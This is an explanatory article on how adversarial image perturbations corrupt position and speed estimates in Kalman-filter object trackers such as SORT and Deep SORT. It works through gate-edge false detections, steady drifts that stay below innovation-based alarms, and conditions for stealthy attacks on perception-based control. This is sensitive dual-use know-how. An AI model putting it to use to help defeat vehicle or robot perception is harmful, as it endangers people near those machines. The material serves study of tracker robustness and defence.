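# How small changes to camera images corrupt position and speed estimates in robotic tracking

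## How a camera-based tracker estimates position and speed

Visual object tracking means following objects through a video. A tracker finds each object in every frame, keeps track of which object is which between frames and, in most robotic uses, estimates each object's speed and direction. Self-driving cars track other vehicles and pedestrians this way, aerial surveillance systems track vehicles on the ground, and many robots use closely related methods to work out their own position. The software that plans a robot's path needs speed and direction estimates to predict where a car will be in a second or two.

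Camera-based trackers commonly work in two stages. A neural network processes each camera image separately and outputs detections, usually one bounding box per object. A Bayes filter, most often a Kalman filter, then combines the detections over time into a state estimate, which is its current best estimate of position, speed and any other tracked quantity. A small, deliberately chosen change to an image, called an adversarial perturbation, can make the neural network output a wrong detection. The filter may then absorb the error, carry it into later estimates or attach the object's stored history to something else.

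Much of the research uses a tracker called SORT or one of its descendants. In *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) built SORT from simple parts to see how well a simple method could perform with a good detector. *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) still treats it as the foundation of the other trackers it compares. These trackers process each frame in five steps: detection, prediction, data association, correction and track management.

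### Detection

The detector turns one image into a list of candidates. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) write each candidate as $h_i = (b_i, c_i, \mathbf{p}_i)$, where $b_i$ holds the position, width and height of a bounding box, $c_i$ is a confidence score between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf{p}_i$ gives a probability for each class of object, such as car or pedestrian. A threshold then removes low-scoring candidates. Bewley and colleagues, who tracked only pedestrians, kept person detections with a probability above 50%.

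The detector processes a single still image, so the box it outputs contains no information about speed. The tracker estimates motion only by comparing boxes across frames.

### Prediction

For each object the tracker stores a track, which consists of a state vector and some history. SORT's state vector has seven parts:

$$\mathbf{s} = [u, v, a, r, \dot u, \dot v, \dot a]^T$$

The pair $(u, v)$ is the centre of the box in pixels, $a is its area and $r$ is its ratio of width to height, which SORT treats as constant. The dotted symbols are rates of change, so $\dot u$ is horizontal speed in the image. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017) introduces Deep SORT, an extension whose eight-part state uses box height instead of area and includes a rate of change for all four box quantities.

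Before the tracker uses the new detections, it predicts where each object should now be. Both systems assume constant velocity. For the horizontal coordinate, with $\Delta t$ as the time between frames, this is simply

$$\hat u_k = u_{k-1} + \Delta t\,\dot u_{k-1}, \qquad \hat{\dot u}_k = \dot u_{k-1}$$

and for the whole state, in matrix form,

$$\hat{\mathbf s}_k = F\mathbf s_{k-1}, \qquad \hat P_k = F P_{k-1} F^T + Q$$

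The hat marks a prediction. $F$ is the transition matrix, which encodes the constant-velocity rule. $P$ is the covariance matrix, which describes the uncertainty in the filter's state estimate. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each part of the state, and the other entries measure how much an error in one part tends to accompany an error in another.

$Q$ is the process noise covariance. Real cars brake and turn, so the constant-velocity rule is always somewhat wrong, and $Q$ adds uncertainty at every step to allow for that. The measurement noise covariance $R$ describes how far detections scatter around the true position. The engineer chooses both $Q$ and $R$. *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (2020), a study of a tracker for aerial video, states the usual assumption that both kinds of noise are Gaussian with a mean of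 zero. A detector that scatters its boxes evenly around the object roughly fits this assumption, but an attacker who pushes the box to the left in every frame violates it by giving the measurement error a nonzero mean.

### Data association

The tracker now has predicted boxes and detected boxes and must decide which belong together. It starts from the innovation, the difference between the measurement it received and the measurement it predicted, and from the covariance of that difference:

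$$\mathbf y_k = \mathbf z_k - H\hat{\mathbf s}_k, \qquad S_k = H\hat P_k H^T + R$$

$\mathbf z_k$ is the detection. The matrix $H$ selects the parts of the state that a detection contains, which are position and size. $S_k$ is the amount of disagreement to expect between the prediction and the detection, given that the prediction is uncertain and the detector is noisy.

Deep SORT uses these two quantities to draw a gate, the region around the prediction inside which a detection may count as the tracked object. The measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

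$$d^2 = \mathbf y_k^T S_k^{-1} \mathbf y_k$$

which expresses the innovation in standard deviations instead of pixels. Wojke and colleagues accept a detection only if $d^2 \le 9.4877$, the value below which 95% of genuine detections should fall when a detection consists of four numbers. Suppose the innovation has a standard deviation of 5 pixels horizontally and the detection agrees with the prediction in every other respect. The box may then lie up to about 15 pixels to one side and still pass. If the object disappears for several frames and the standard deviation grows to 10 pixels, the limit moves out to about 31.

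Wojke and colleagues noticed that when two tracks could match the same detection, the Mahalanobis distance favours the more uncertain track, because the same gap in pixels amounts to fewer standard deviations for that track. They added a matching cascade that assigns detections to recently seen tracks first.

Instead of a gate, SORT requires a minimum overlap between two boxes, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover (intersection over union, or IoU). If two boxes of equal size are offset sideways by half their width, their IoU is one third, so a minimum of one third would just allow that shift. The allowed error in pixels therefore grows with the size of the box, and is larger for a nearby vehicle that fills much of the image than for a distant one.

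The tracker usually has to match several tracks with several detections at once. It scores how poorly each possible pair matches, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total score. SORT bases this score only on how little the boxes overlap. Deep SORT adds a second neural network, which condenses the appearance of each box into a short vector and compares it with the last 100 vectors stored for the track. This helps the tracker recover an object's identity after it has passed behind something, but it also gives an attacker another network to target. For sequences with strong camera motion, Wojke and colleagues based the score on appearance alone and used the Mahalanobis gate only to exclude implausible positions.

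### Correction

Once a detection has a track, the filter moves the prediction toward it:

$$K_k = \hat P_k H^T S_k^{-1}, \qquad \mathbf s_k = \hat{\mathbf s}_k + K_k\mathbf y_k, \qquad P_k = (I - K_kH)\hat P_k$$

$K_k$ is the Kalman gain, the set of weights that determines how far the innovation moves each part of the state, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The gain is large when the prediction is uncertain, which moves the estimate close to the detection, but a large $R$ reduces the gain and keeps the estimate near the prediction. The ratio of $Q$ to $R$ therefore largely determines how strongly the filter responds to any single box, whether or not the box is correct.

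The innovation does not appear in the last equation, which matters a good deal under attack. Unless the engineer adds a separate check, a standard Kalman filter reports the same uncertainty after a correction whether the detection fell exactly on the prediction or at the edge of the gate.

The detection contains no speed, yet the correction changes the speed estimate as well. In one dimension the two gains are

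$$k_{u} = \frac{\hat P_{uu}}{\hat P_{uu} + R}, \qquad k_{\dot u} = \frac{\hat P_{u\dot u}}{\hat P_{uu} + R}$$

where $\hat P_{u\dot u}$ is the covariance between the position error and the speed error. The prediction step creates that covariance. If the stored speed is too low, the predicted position falls short too, so a detection ahead of the prediction is evidence that both figures need to rise. This is how a filter gets speed out of boxes, and it does so whatever the reason for the gap.

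A misplaced box can cause a large speed error in a new track, because SORT starts each track at zero speed with a large uncertainty. For example, let the initial variance be 4 for position (in square pixels) and 100 for speed, let $R$ be 4, and leave out $Q$. One frame later, the predicted position variance is 104 and the covariance is 100, so the position gain is 104/108, or about 0.96, and the speed gain is 100/108, or about 0.93. If an object moves 12 pixels to the right, its estimated speed is 11.1 pixels per frame. If the detector places the box 5 pixels too far to the right, the innovation becomes 17 and the estimated speed rises to 15.7 pixels per frame. The difference of 4.6 pixels per frame is nearly 140 pixels per second at 30 frames per second. An established track normally has a smaller speed gain, so the same shift changes its speed estimate less.

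### Track management

Detectors sometimes miss objects or output boxes where there is no object, so a tracker should not drop a track after one missed detection or start one from a single box. Two thresholds control when tracks start and end.

The creation threshold is the number of frames in which an object must appear before its track counts. Deep SORT requires a match in each of a track's first three frames and deletes the track otherwise. The deletion threshold is the number of frames a track may go without a match. Without a match, the tracker relies on prediction alone, moving the box at its last estimated speed while the uncertainty grows. Bewley and colleagues set this threshold to one frame, partly because they considered constant velocity a poor model of how people move. Deep SORT allows 30 frames.

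Driving systems may wait longer before creating or deleting a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the first study of attacks on the combined detector and tracker, used settings from earlier work that create a track after 0.2 seconds of detections and delete it after 2 seconds without one. At 30 frames per second, these are 6 and 60 frames. The planner can therefore still receive a position for an object that has gone undetected for well over a second. But a track with a wrong speed can also keep moving for two seconds without a detection, and a real object that has lost its track stays absent from the output until the detector has found it in six frames.

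### How an attacker computes a perturbation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the vulnerability of neural networks to small input changes to their nearly linear behaviour on inputs with very many dimensions. Consider a single linear unit that multiplies each element of an input $x$ by the corresponding weight in $w$ and adds up the results. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the output by $w^T\eta$. If no element of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in magnitude, the attacker gets the largest increase from $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which raises each pixel value by $\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where the weight is negative. With $n$ inputs and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$.

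The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the cap $\epsilon$ stays the same. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, changing each value by 0.01 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight moves the output by about 9. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its signs are unrelated to those of the weights, so the contributions mostly cancel.

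A real network is not a single linear unit, but its gradient can take the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method is

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the cost that the network's training reduces, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the correct answer. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the cost, whereas the attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes the image $x$ to raise it. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer steps the other way, down the cost for that answer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the usual refinement, which replaces the single step with many small ones and clips the total to $\pm\epsilon$. It generally finds better perturbations, at the price of more computation.

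An attacker targeting a detector needs an objective function defined over its bounding boxes. Wu and colleagues use one that rises as confidence scores go up and boxes get smaller. Increasing it fills the image with small false detections, and decreasing it suppresses real ones. Jia and colleagues combine a term that removes the target's box with a term that creates a box with a chosen shape and location.

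### What the attacker may change, and what access that takes

Studies differ in how much of the image the attacker may alter, and this decides what a result means outside the laboratory.

In the classic digital setting, the attacker computes a new perturbation for every image and may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, a person sees no difference. The attacker needs the network's architecture and weights (white-box access) to compute the gradient directly, must start the optimisation from the actual frame, and must be able to rewrite the image between the camera and the network. On a moving robot, the attacker has to compute and apply the perturbation before the next frame arrives, or at least before the scene has changed much.

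With a universal perturbation, an attacker doesn't have to compute a new perturbation for each frame. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one fixed pattern that changes a classifier's answer on most natural images. For each sample image on which the current pattern fails, their algorithm computes the smallest addition that would push the image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds it to the pattern and scales the result back to the permitted size. It repeats the pass through the samples until the pattern works on the desired share of them. In one setting, the pattern could change each pixel value by at most 10, where the brightest value in an image averaged about 250.

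The attacker can do all this in advance and then only has to add the pattern to each frame. *CD-UAP* (2020) also points out this advantage, but notes that earlier universal methods gave no control over which classes were affected. The attacker still needs access to the image stream, but may not need the weights of the network under attack. In image classification, a pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on one network changed the answers of five others on more than half of the images. This result does not show that a pattern will transfer equally well between detectors.

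In a local patch attack, the attacker changes only a small area of the image, such as a sticker on the back of a car, but may alter the pixels there as much as necessary, so the patch is plainly visible. An attacker who can put the patch in front of the camera needs no access to the robot's software, but designing the patch by gradient still requires the detector's weights or a substitute network similar enough for the patch to transfer. A printed patch also has to work at different distances and viewing angles, in different lighting, and despite the camera's limits. Not every patch in the literature meets these requirements. Jia and colleagues restricted their changes to a patch area but computed its pixels separately for each attacked frame of a recorded clip, which a sticker cannot reproduce.

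Attacks on tracking often assume that the attacker also knows the filter. *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* gives the attacker access to $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$. Jia and colleagues' algorithm runs the tracker to find how far a box can move and still match its track. These assumptions are sensible for finding the worst case, but they leave open how often a real attacker would have this knowledge.

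### The errors that reach the filter

The filter receives boxes rather than the image, so a perturbation can affect it only through errors in those boxes. Three kinds of box error can affect the position and speed estimates.

When a detection is missing, the tracker has no innovation with which to correct its prediction. It continues the track from prediction alone, the track's uncertainty grows, and the tracker starts counting misses toward deleting the track. The Mahalanobis gate grows with the uncertainty, so it may also admit another object's detection, and the tracker would then update the track with a wrong measurement.

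A shifted detection still covers part of the real object but is off to one side. If the detection passes association, the whole shift enters the innovation, and the gain divides the shift between position and speed as in the calculation above. If it fails, the tracker treats the object as missed and the box as a stray detection. The attacker therefore has an incentive to shift the box as far as the association limit allows.

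A false detection corresponds to no real object. It can start a new track if it persists long enough to pass the creation threshold, or it can be matched to an existing track in place of the real detection, especially if the perturbation also suppresses the real box. Jia and colleagues' attack uses the second route, erasing the true box and creating a similar one slightly to the side. The filter then receives the same input as it would from a shifted detection.

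*Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* analyses only wrong classifications, which make the network miss an object. It excludes biased measurements of the object's position on the ground that control methods already guard against them.

### How researchers measure the damage

The most direct measures are position error and speed error, the distances between the estimated and true values:

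$$e^{\text{pos}}_k = \lVert \mathbf p_k - \mathbf p^{*}_k \rVert, \qquad e^{\text{speed}}_k = \lVert \dot{\mathbf p}_k - \dot{\mathbf p}^{*}_k \rVert$$

Here $\mathbf p_k$ is the estimated position, $\dot{\mathbf p}_k$ is the estimated velocity, and the star marks the true value. Some studies use a reference other than the true value. The aerial-video study compares the attacked state estimate with the same tracker's estimate from unaltered images. This isolates the effect of the attack but leaves out any error the tracker already had.

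Research on tracking several objects at once mostly reports other scores, which begin by pairing predicted boxes one-to-one with true boxes in each frame, provided that they overlap enough (50% is a common minimum). Pairs are true positives (TP), unpaired true boxes are false negatives (FN), and unpaired predictions are false positives (FP). Multiple Object Tracking Accuracy, or MOTA, adds up the errors over the whole video:

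$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{FN} + \text{FP} + \text{IDSW}}{\text{GT}}$$

IDSW is the number of identity switches, or times when a true object's track label changes, and GT is the total number of true boxes. A perfect tracker scores 100%, and the score has no lower limit. Thirty false boxes in a scene with ten true ones give −200% even if the tracker makes no other errors, so an attack that adds many false boxes can produce a large negative score.

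IDF1 matches whole trajectories instead of single boxes. *MOTChallenge* (2020), the paper for a widely used benchmark, describes it as a measure of how well a tracker preserves identity over the entire sequence:

$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2\,\text{IDTP}}{2\,\text{IDTP} + \text{IDFP} + \text{IDFN}}$$

IDTP is the number of boxes on which a predicted trajectory agrees with the true trajectory assigned to it. IDFP is the number of remaining predicted boxes, and IDFN is the number of remaining true boxes.

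Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, argued that MOTA puts too much weight on detection and IDF1 too much on identity. Their own score, Higher Order Tracking Accuracy, is the geometric mean of a detection score and an association score:

$$\text{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\text{DetA}_\alpha \cdot \text{AssA}_\alpha}$$

DetA is TP/(TP + FN + FP). AssA is the average, over all correctly detected boxes, of the share of the predicted and true trajectories through each box that coincide. The final score is the mean over 19 overlap thresholds $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.95, so poorly aligned boxes also lower it.

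The scores can differ widely for the same event. Suppose a tracker follows one object perfectly for 100 frames, except that the object's label changes halfway through. MOTA counts one error and gives 99%. IDF1 counts only one of the two halves as correct and gives 50%. HOTA gives about 71%.

MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA all score detection and identity, and HOTA also scores how well the boxes align, but none of them measures speed. MOTP (Multiple Object Tracking Precision) measures only position. The *TUMTraf V2X Cooperative Perception Dataset* (2024) defines it as an average distance, so lower is better, while Luiten and colleagues define it as an average overlap, so higher is better. A track can therefore have a badly wrong speed without affecting any of these scores, as long as its box still covers the object. The speed error affects them only if it later moves the box off the object.

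## Filter theory: how a false measurement becomes a position and speed error

A Kalman filter moves its prediction toward each detection in proportion to the innovation, the difference between the two. If the tracker accepts a false detection, short algebra gives the exact position and speed errors that result.

### The error recursion

Let $\mathbf e_k$ be the estimated state minus the true state in frame $k$. Let $\boldsymbol\delta_k$ be the error in the detection, so that $\mathbf z_k = H\mathbf s^{*}_k + \boldsymbol\delta_k$, where the star again marks the true value. Suppose for now that the object moves at exactly constant velocity. The prediction step multiplies the estimate by $F$, and the object's own motion does the same to the true state, so the prediction has an error of $F\mathbf e_{k-1}$. The innovation is then $\boldsymbol\delta_k - HF\mathbf e_{k-1}$. Adding $K$ times the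 innovation to the prediction gives

$$\mathbf e_k = (I-KH)F\,\mathbf e_{k-1} + K\boldsymbol\delta_k$$

The first term is the old error that remains after the correction. The second is the part of the new measurement error that enters the estimate.

Even without an attack, real objects accelerate and real detectors scatter their boxes a little. These effects add separate terms to the error, because the filter is linear and its gain does not depend on the detections. If an engineer runs the same filter on the same scene with and without an attack, the difference between the two estimates obeys the recursion exactly. Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the recursion in this form, with the sign reversed, to study attackers who alter sensor messages on a control network. From here on, $\mathbf e_k$ is this difference,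 the error that the attack adds.

An added error fades if the matrix $(I-KH)F$ is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any vector toward zero. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016) gives the same condition for a Kalman filter's average error to go to zero when there is no attack.

A numerical example makes the recursion easier to follow. It uses one axis of the image, with one frame as the unit of time, and borrows its settings from the aerial-video tracker in *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems*. The state is position and speed, the process noise constant is 3, and detections scatter around the true position with a standard deviation of 5 pixels:

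$$F=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad H=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix},\quad Q=3^2\begin{bmatrix}1/3&1/2\\1/2&1\end{bmatrix},\quad R=5^2$$

After a few frames of ordinary tracking, the covariance settles. The variance of the predicted position is then 49.8 square pixels and the variance of the innovation is 74.8, which is a standard deviation of 8.6 pixels. The position gain is 0.67 and the speed gain is 0.35 per frame. The gate is 2 standard deviations, or 17.3 pixels to either side of the prediction. With these gains,

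$$(I-KH)F=\begin{bmatrix}0.33&0.33\\-0.35&0.65\end{bmatrix}$$

This matrix is stable. It multiplies an error by about 0.58 per frame on average, so less than 5% of the error remains after six frames.

### A jump, a constant offset and a steady drift

The table gives the added errors for three kinds of false detection, all small enough to pass the gate. In the first, the box is 10 pixels too far to the right in one frame and correct afterwards. In the second, it stays 10 pixels too far to the right. In the third, it moves 3 pixels further to the right of the object in every frame. Positions and innovations are in pixels, and speeds are in pixels per frame.

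| | Frame 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-frame jump: position error | 6.7 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| One-frame jump: speed error | 3.5 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Constant offset: position error | 6.7 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Constant offset: speed error | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Constant offset: change in innovation | 10.0 | −0.1 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.2 | −1.0 |
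| Steady drift: position error | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 18.0 |
| Steady drift: speed error | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Steady drift: change in innovation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

As the jump quickly fades, the speed error changes sign. Once the detections are correct again, they lie behind the prediction, so the filter lowers its speed estimate. A planner would first receive a speed that is too high, then one that is slightly too low for a few frames.

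A constant offset of $d$ pixels eventually produces a position error of $d$ pixels and no speed error. When $\mathbf e = (d, 0)$ in the recursion, the prediction leaves the error unchanged. The detection is also off by $d$, so the attack adds nothing to the innovation and the error stays at $(d, 0)$. The offset causes a speed error only at the start, when the box shifts away from the object and the filter treats the shift as motion.

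For a steady drift of $c$ pixels per frame, the recursion has the solution

$$\mathbf e_k = \begin{bmatrix} ck\\ c\end{bmatrix}$$

The position error grows by $c$ in every frame and the speed error stays at $c$. The predicted position is wrong by $c(k-1)+c = ck$, the same error as in the detection, so here too the attack's contribution to the innovation falls to zero. In the example, the estimated speed is wrong by about the full 3 pixels per frame from the fourth frame on, or 90 pixels per second at 30 frames per second.

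The filter cannot correct either error because an offset and a steady drift both fit the constant-velocity rule. An object that was 10 pixels further right, or moving 3 pixels per frame faster, would produce the same detections.

Many systems monitor the innovation for signs of a fault or an attack. They usually use the chi-squared test, described in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017). It raises an alarm when the innovation's squared Mahalanobis distance, which Deep SORT also uses for its gate, exceeds a threshold. Without an attack, this squared distance follows a known distribution, so the threshold determines the false alarm rate exactly. No threshold reduces that rate to zero, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit.

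In the one-axis example, a threshold of 2 standard deviations triggers an alarm in 4.6% of ordinary frames. The 3-pixel drift raises this rate to 5.9% in the first two frames, but it returns to 4.6% within a few more frames. After that the innovations have their normal size and an average of zero, so neither a longer window nor a stricter threshold would reveal the drift.

A drift is still harder to produce by altering camera images than by altering numerical measurements directly. After one second, the false box in the example is 90 pixels from the real object, over whatever else is in the image at that point. The attacker has to make the network output a box there, suppress the real box, and keep the false one moving smoothly.

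### A false detection at the edge of the gate

An attacker who has only a frame or two can do the most damage by placing the false detection at the edge of the gate. If the prediction is exactly right and the perturbation replaces the real detection with one 17.3 pixels ahead, the tracker accepts the false detection. The filter then moves the estimated position forward by $0.67 \times 17.3 = 11.5$ pixels and raises the estimated speed by $0.35 \times 17.3 = 6.0$ pixels per frame.

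The attack then stops. In the next frame, the prediction is $11.5 + 6.0 = 17.5$ pixels ahead of the real object. The detector finds the object at its true position, but this is just outside the 17.3-pixel gate, so the tracker rejects the detection. Because the prediction is not corrected, the false speed adds another 6.0 pixels in the following frame, increasing the error to 23.5 pixels.

Rejecting the detection also increases the filter's uncertainty. The standard deviation of the innovation rises from 8.6 to 12.3 pixels, and the gate widens to 24.6 pixels. The real object is now inside the gate by about a pixel. If the tracker accepts its detection, the gains for that frame are 0.83 and 0.34, and the correction reduces the errors to 3.9 pixels and −2.1 pixels per frame. The attack then causes one missed correction and a few frames of wrong speed.

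The track recovers this way only if no other detection is closer to the prediction. Suppose a second vehicle drives 30 pixels ahead of the first at the same speed, and the tracker follows only one vehicle and takes the nearest detection inside the gate. In the first frame after the attack, the second vehicle is 12.5 pixels from the prediction and the real target is 17.5 pixels away. The tracker accepts the second vehicle's detection, and the correction pulls the track toward that vehicle. A tracker that also tracks the second vehicle has some protection, because one-to-one matching would normally assign that vehicle's detection to its own track.

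A second false frame causes much larger errors than the first. If the attacker again places the detection at the edge of the gate, the position error after the correction is 29.0 pixels and the speed error is 12.0 pixels per frame. In the next frame the prediction is 41.0 pixels ahead of the real object. The gate widens with every miss, but the prediction also moves 12 pixels farther from the object each frame. The tracker therefore rejects twelve correct detections in a row before the gate includes the object again. By then the gate extends 190 pixels to either side. SORT allows only one missed frame, so it would have deleted the track long before that. Deep SORT allows 30 and would keep the track, but with a gate that wide, it could match the track to almost any nearby object.

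### What changing Q and R does

Lowering the gain seems an obvious defence, and an engineer can do it by raising $R$ or lowering $Q$. Doubling the measurement noise setting from 5 to 10 pixels gives the same steady gains as halving the process noise constant from 3 to 1.5, because those gains depend only on the ratio of the two settings. However, the two changes affect the gate differently.

| Process noise constant | Measurement noise (pixels) | Position gain | Speed gain | Gate (pixels) | Position shift at gate edge | Speed shift at gate edge |
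|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 17.3 | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 29.5 | 15.9 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 14.7 | 7.9 | 3.0 |

Either change helps against a shift of fixed size. A 10-pixel jump now adds 2.0 pixels per frame to the speed instead of 3.5. But raising $R$ also widens the gate, so an attacker who shifts the measurement as far as the gate allows can cause a larger position error than before and exactly the same speed error.

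The speed error stays the same because, once the covariance has settled, each correction must remove as much speed variance as $Q$ adds per frame, which is $3^2$ in the example. A correction removes $k_{\dot u}^2 S$, so $k_{\dot u}\sqrt S = 3$ whatever the value of $R$. A false measurement at the edge of a 2-standard-deviation gate therefore shifts the speed by $2 \times 3 = 6$ pixels per frame.

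Lowering $Q$ reduces this number, but it also reduces the tracker's ability to follow real manoeuvres. If an object's speed increases by $a$ in every frame, the filter can keep up only if the innovation settles at $a/k_{\dot u}$. In the example, this value is inside the gate as long as $a$ is below 6 pixels per frame per frame, and halving the process noise constant lowers that limit to 3. In this model, the largest false speed change that one accepted detection can cause equals the largest steady acceleration that the tracker can follow.

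A lower ratio of $Q$ to $R$ makes it easier for the tracker to recover from a single false frame. After a false detection at the edge of the gate, the next prediction is wrong by the width of the gate times the sum of the two gains. With the original settings that sum is 1.01, so the real object falls just outside the gate. With the lower gains it is 0.74, so the tracker accepts the next correct detection. After two false frames in a row, the object is outside the gate with any of the three settings.

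These results apply to gates that grow with the filter's uncertainty. SORT's minimum overlap does not depend on $R$, so raising $R$ in SORT reduces the damage from a false box even when the box is as far off as the overlap test allows. A higher $R$ also slows the filter's response to real changes of speed, and a prediction that adjusts too slowly when a car brakes may fail the overlap test.

### Why the whole tracker is discontinuous

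In a linear filter, doubling the measurement error doubles the resulting error in the estimate. This no longer holds when the tracker uses a gate, which rejects detections too far from the prediction. In the example, a false detection 17.2 pixels from the prediction moves the estimate by 11.4 pixels, but the tracker rejects one 17.4 pixels away, so the estimate is unaffected. A larger detection error can therefore do less harm than a smaller one, and a tiny difference in the image can determine whether the tracker accepts a false detection.

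Data association also causes jumps in the estimate. When two detections are almost equally far from a prediction, a shift of a fraction of a pixel can change which one the tracker picks, and the next estimate moves toward a different object. When the Hungarian algorithm matches several tracks at once, a small change in one score can change the matches of other tracks.

The error recursion therefore holds only for a given sequence of matching decisions. In a frame with an accepted detection of the right object, the old error is multiplied by $(I-K_kH)F$, which tends to shrink it. In a frame without a match, it is multiplied by $F$ alone, which preserves the speed error and adds it to the position error. Each miss also changes the covariance, and therefore the next gain and gate.

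Finding the worst outcome of an attack therefore requires a separate calculation for each pattern of accepted, rejected and mismatched detections, not just a check of the largest possible shift. Even with two possible outcomes per frame, ten frames give 1,024 patterns.

### When an attacker can avoid detection indefinitely

Control theorists have studied false measurements for longer than researchers have studied attacks on camera-based trackers. Their central question is when an attacker who controls some sensors can make the error as large as desired without causing noticeably more alarms. The recursion has a second form that helps to answer it. If $\Delta\mathbf y_k$ is the change that the attack makes to the innovation, then

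$$\mathbf e_k = F\mathbf e_{k-1} + K\Delta\mathbf y_k$$

*Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* notes that a stealthy attacker must keep the change in the innovations bounded. Whether small, bounded values of $\Delta\mathbf y_k$ can add up to an unbounded error depends on $F$. If $F$ shrinks every error, the total error stays bounded.

The constant-velocity matrix does not shrink errors. If the attacker shifts every innovation by 1 pixel, the speed error in the example grows by 0.35 pixels per frame with each new frame. After 30 frames, the speed error is 10.4 pixels per frame and the position error is 171 pixels, although the alarm rate has risen only from 4.6% to 4.7%. A monitor that averaged the innovations could detect the constant shift, but it would need about 300 frames before the average was two standard deviations above zero.

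Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, analysed a linear system with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter, a controller and a failure detector. The attacker falsifies the readings of some sensors and tries to destabilise the system without triggering the detector. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the attack to succeed. Mo and Sinopoli later acknowledged that their proof of one theorem was wrong, though the theorem is correct, and posted a sketch of a new proof.

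Later work calls a system "perfectly attackable" if a stealthy attacker can make its estimation error grow without limit. According to *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020), a linear system with a Kalman filter is perfectly attackable if and only if the plant (the physical system whose state the filter estimates) is unstable and the sensors the attacker controls respond to its unstable motions.

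A constant-velocity model is a borderline case because both eigenvalues of $F$, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular directions, are exactly 1. Many textbooks call a model unstable only when an eigenvalue is above 1. Jovanov and Pajic also count an eigenvalue of size 1 as unstable, because the effect of a bounded input can then build up over time, as it does in the example. The sensor condition also holds for a tracker whose only sensor is a camera, since the detections respond directly to position. A radar that measured the same position would make the attack harder, because its innovations would grow as the estimate drifted unless the attacker falsified the radar as well.

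The attacker in these studies can set a sensor reading to any value. Jovanov and Pajic prove that the error stays bounded even if the system authenticates messages only occasionally, because the attacker must either stop at those moments or risk detection. Authentication protects the link between a sensor and the filter, but it doesn't stop an attacker from putting a patch in front of the camera, since the camera would send an authentic image of the patch.

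Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, extended the theory to machines that steer by camera, including machines with nonlinear dynamics and neural-network controllers. They define stealth without reference to any particular test. An attack is stealthy if no possible detector's rate of correct alarms can exceed its rate of false alarms by more than a small margin $\nu$. They show that an attack meets this definition if the probability distribution $\mathbf Q$ of the sensor data under attack stays close to the normal distribution of the data, $\mathbf P$:

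$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf Q\,\|\,\mathbf P)\le\log\frac{1}{1-\nu^2}$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

The attack replaces each camera image with the one the camera would have produced if the machine were in a slightly different state. The difference between the real and false states starts tiny and follows the machine's own equations of motion, so it grows by itself if the machine is unstable. The controller, working normally, keeps the false state near its target and so pushes the real machine away from it. A steady drift in a tracker works on the same principle, but it corrupts only the estimate and doesn't affect the tracked object's motion.

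The proof assumes that the plant diverges without control and returns to its operating point at an exponential rate with the controller. It also assumes that the attacker knows the plant's dynamics completely, has enough computing power to plan ahead, and replaces the images and changes any other sensor readings to match them. For a nonlinear plant, the attacker gets the best stealth with an accurate running estimate of the true state. Without one, stealth becomes harder to guarantee the further the attacker wants to push the machine. A linear plant doesn't require this estimate, because the difference between the real and the false state evolves in the same way wherever the machine is.

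Better control can therefore make an attack harder to detect. The faster the controller returns the machine to its target, the sooner the false data become indistinguishable from normal data. If the network's ordinary errors are large, Khazraei and colleagues can no longer guarantee stealth for a linear plant, but such errors would also degrade control of the machine even without an attack.

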